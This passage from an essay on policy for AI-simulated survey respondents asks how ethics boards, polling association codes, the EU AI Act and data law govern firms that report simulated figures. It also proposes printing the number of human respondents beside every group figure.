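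Research ethics boards protect human subjects, and a silicon sample of invented people has none. Rothschild and colleagues explain that US federal rules define a human subject as someone from whom a researcher obtains data through interaction or intervention, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains. A study that interviews nobody and uses no identifiable records therefore usually needs no review, but one that builds twins from identifiable interview transcripts probably does. Rothschild and colleagues warn that people in supposedly anonymous data may also count as human subjects if AI can identify them.

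The federal rules mainly bind institutions that receive federal research money, so they don't cover most vendors. Even when a board reviews a study, under the rules it should not count the findings' possible long-range effects on public policy as a risk, such as a council closing bus stops because of a false figure. The board might protect the person whose transcript was used to create a twin, but not the thousands of people the twin is supposed to represent.

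### Firms that no association can expel

Median Strategies belonged to no association that could have expelled it. The table shows whom each rule binds and the heaviest penalty.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AAPOR's code | Members have pledged to, and AAPOR expects all opinion researchers to | Loss of membership, or public censure for non-members |
| Insights Association's code | Members | Public expulsion for at least two years |
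| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | Providers and professional users of AI systems in the EU | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU data protection law | Organisations that process personal data in the EU, and many that do so elsewhere | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| French polling law | People who conduct, publish or commission election polls in France | A fine of €75,000 |

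For small companies, the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000.

Anyone may complain to AAPOR about any person or firm, but it can do little to non-members beyond declaring publicly that they broke the code. ESOMAR examines non-members only when it considers this necessary to protect its ethical standards or the reputation of research, and its *Disciplinary Procedures* (2026) allow it to ask them to stop. The American Association of Political Consultants, whose members run many of the campaigns that might buy simulations, applies its code only to active members, whom it can suspend or expel for serious violations.

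These procedures are also slow. AAPOR's rules allow 45 days to decide whether a complaint deserves action, and an investigation can add about three months. That is longer than most campaigns have left when a suspicious poll appears. Research Live's *AAPOR calls out Strategic Vision over poll disclosure* describes how the association spent more than a year asking a polling firm for basic information before finding it in violation for not providing all of it. The chair of AAPOR's standards committee stressed that the investigation had not dealt with the accuracy of the polls.

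Public censure can hurt a firm that wants to keep selling polls, because news organisations and polling websites may drop it, but it has very little effect on someone who plans to close the firm in two weeks. In such cases, the checks that editors and polling websites make before they report a poll's results matter more than any code.

### When a headline repeats the number

Even when a vendor discloses everything, others can repeat its figure without the disclosures. The city's statement about the buses is more than 250 words long, and a headline has room for about ten. A headline such as "43% of disabled residents back bus plan" would leave out both the model and the 80 people.

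AAPOR's code requires researchers to correct factual distortions of their data by clients and partners. If the distortion was public, the correction must appear in a forum as similar as possible to the original one. If a client misrepresented a simulated majority on television, for example, a correction on the pollster's own website would not be enough. But the code does not bind journalists who repeat the claim, and corrections usually reach fewer people than the original did.

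EU law doesn't close this gap. According to the law firm Covington's summary of the draft guidelines on Article 50, people who only pass on AI content made by others aren't deployers. The final guidelines encourage such people to keep the marks that providers add, but don't require it. In any case, a retyped percentage has no mark for software to detect.

A label is most likely to stay with a simulated figure if it is part of the claim. "AI model predicts 58% of disabled residents would back bus plan" fits in a headline, and anyone who wanted to turn it into a poll result would have to rewrite it. Vendors and press officers could write every simulated figure this way. In *AI Simulations of Audience Attitudes and Policy Preferences*, Wihbey and D'Alonzo advise communications staff to be transparent about simulations and keep human samples as the standard.

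### An honest label on a wrong result

Suppose the developer who wants to demolish an old market hires a firm that interviews 1,000 residents, 20 of whom are Somali. The firm adds 300 simulated Somali residents to "boost" that group. Ten of the 20 real people support demolition, and so do 186 of the 300 simulated ones. The firm reports that 61% of Somali respondents (196 of 320) support demolition.

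The firm accurately discloses that it interviewed 1,000 people, that AI generated another 300 responses and how it did so, and that researchers checked the model against national polls. But only 6% of the answers behind the 61% came from Somali people. Under AAPOR's code, the firm must give the number of human responses from each source, but it doesn't have to break them down by group. Anyone who wants the number of Somali interviews has to ask, and the firm then has 30 days to answer, by which time the council may have voted.

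The code also bars researchers from knowingly choosing methods that yield misleading conclusions, and from knowingly suggesting more confidence than their data justifies. A complaint under these rules could succeed if the firm knew that its model simulated Somali residents poorly. A firm that never checked can truthfully say it didn't know, so the rules give firms a reason not to check.

Article 50 doesn't help either, because its labels show where content came from, not whether it is accurate. A label might even make a false figure more persuasive, since a company that discloses its method seems trustworthy.

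### Stronger rules

The easiest improvement would be to print the number of human answers next to every figure for a group. The developer's claim would then read "61% of Somali respondents (20 people and 300 simulated answers)". Pollsters already have these numbers. Members of the British Polling Council must publish, within two working days, the weighted and unweighted number of respondents for every demographic group they report. The main objection is that the numbers would clutter news reports, but that seems acceptable if they show readers that a claim about a whole community depends on 20 people.

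Reporting the model's error for each group, as Kutzner and colleagues propose, would reveal more, but the error is hard to measure for small groups. With 20 human answers, the margin of error is about 22 points, so a 12-point gap between the real and simulated Somali residents could easily be due to chance. Firms could also test only questions the model handles well, or combine small groups until the errors cancelled out. A rule could address some of these problems by making firms name the groups in advance and print "unknown" where they have too few human answers. Clients should see that this would put "unknown" beside many of the groups for which simulation is most tempting.

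Regulators or associations could go further and ban published percentages for any group with fewer than a set number of human respondents. Pew's minimum of 100 is an obvious model. A random national survey would need about 5,000 interviews to include 100 members of a group that makes up 2% of the population, and few charities or local newspapers could afford that. The rule might remove small minorities from published research altogether. It could also push firms towards opt-in panels, where people who falsely claim to belong to a minority would count towards the minimum. These are good reasons not to ban all research below the threshold, but the rule would apply only to percentages. A charity that had spoken to 30 Somali residents could still report what they told it.

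Another proposal is to let members of the simulated group review the simulation before publication. They might notice a badly chosen question or an implausible answer that no statistical test would catch.

But the objections to collective consent apply here too, since it is unclear who may speak for the group and reviewers might suppress an embarrassing finding. Unpaid reviewing would also be another burden on people whom researchers already consult too often or ignore. A city could reduce these problems by paying several reviewers with different views and printing their comments beside the result, without giving them a veto. It would still need to interview a random sample, because reviewers can't establish what percentage of the group supports a plan.
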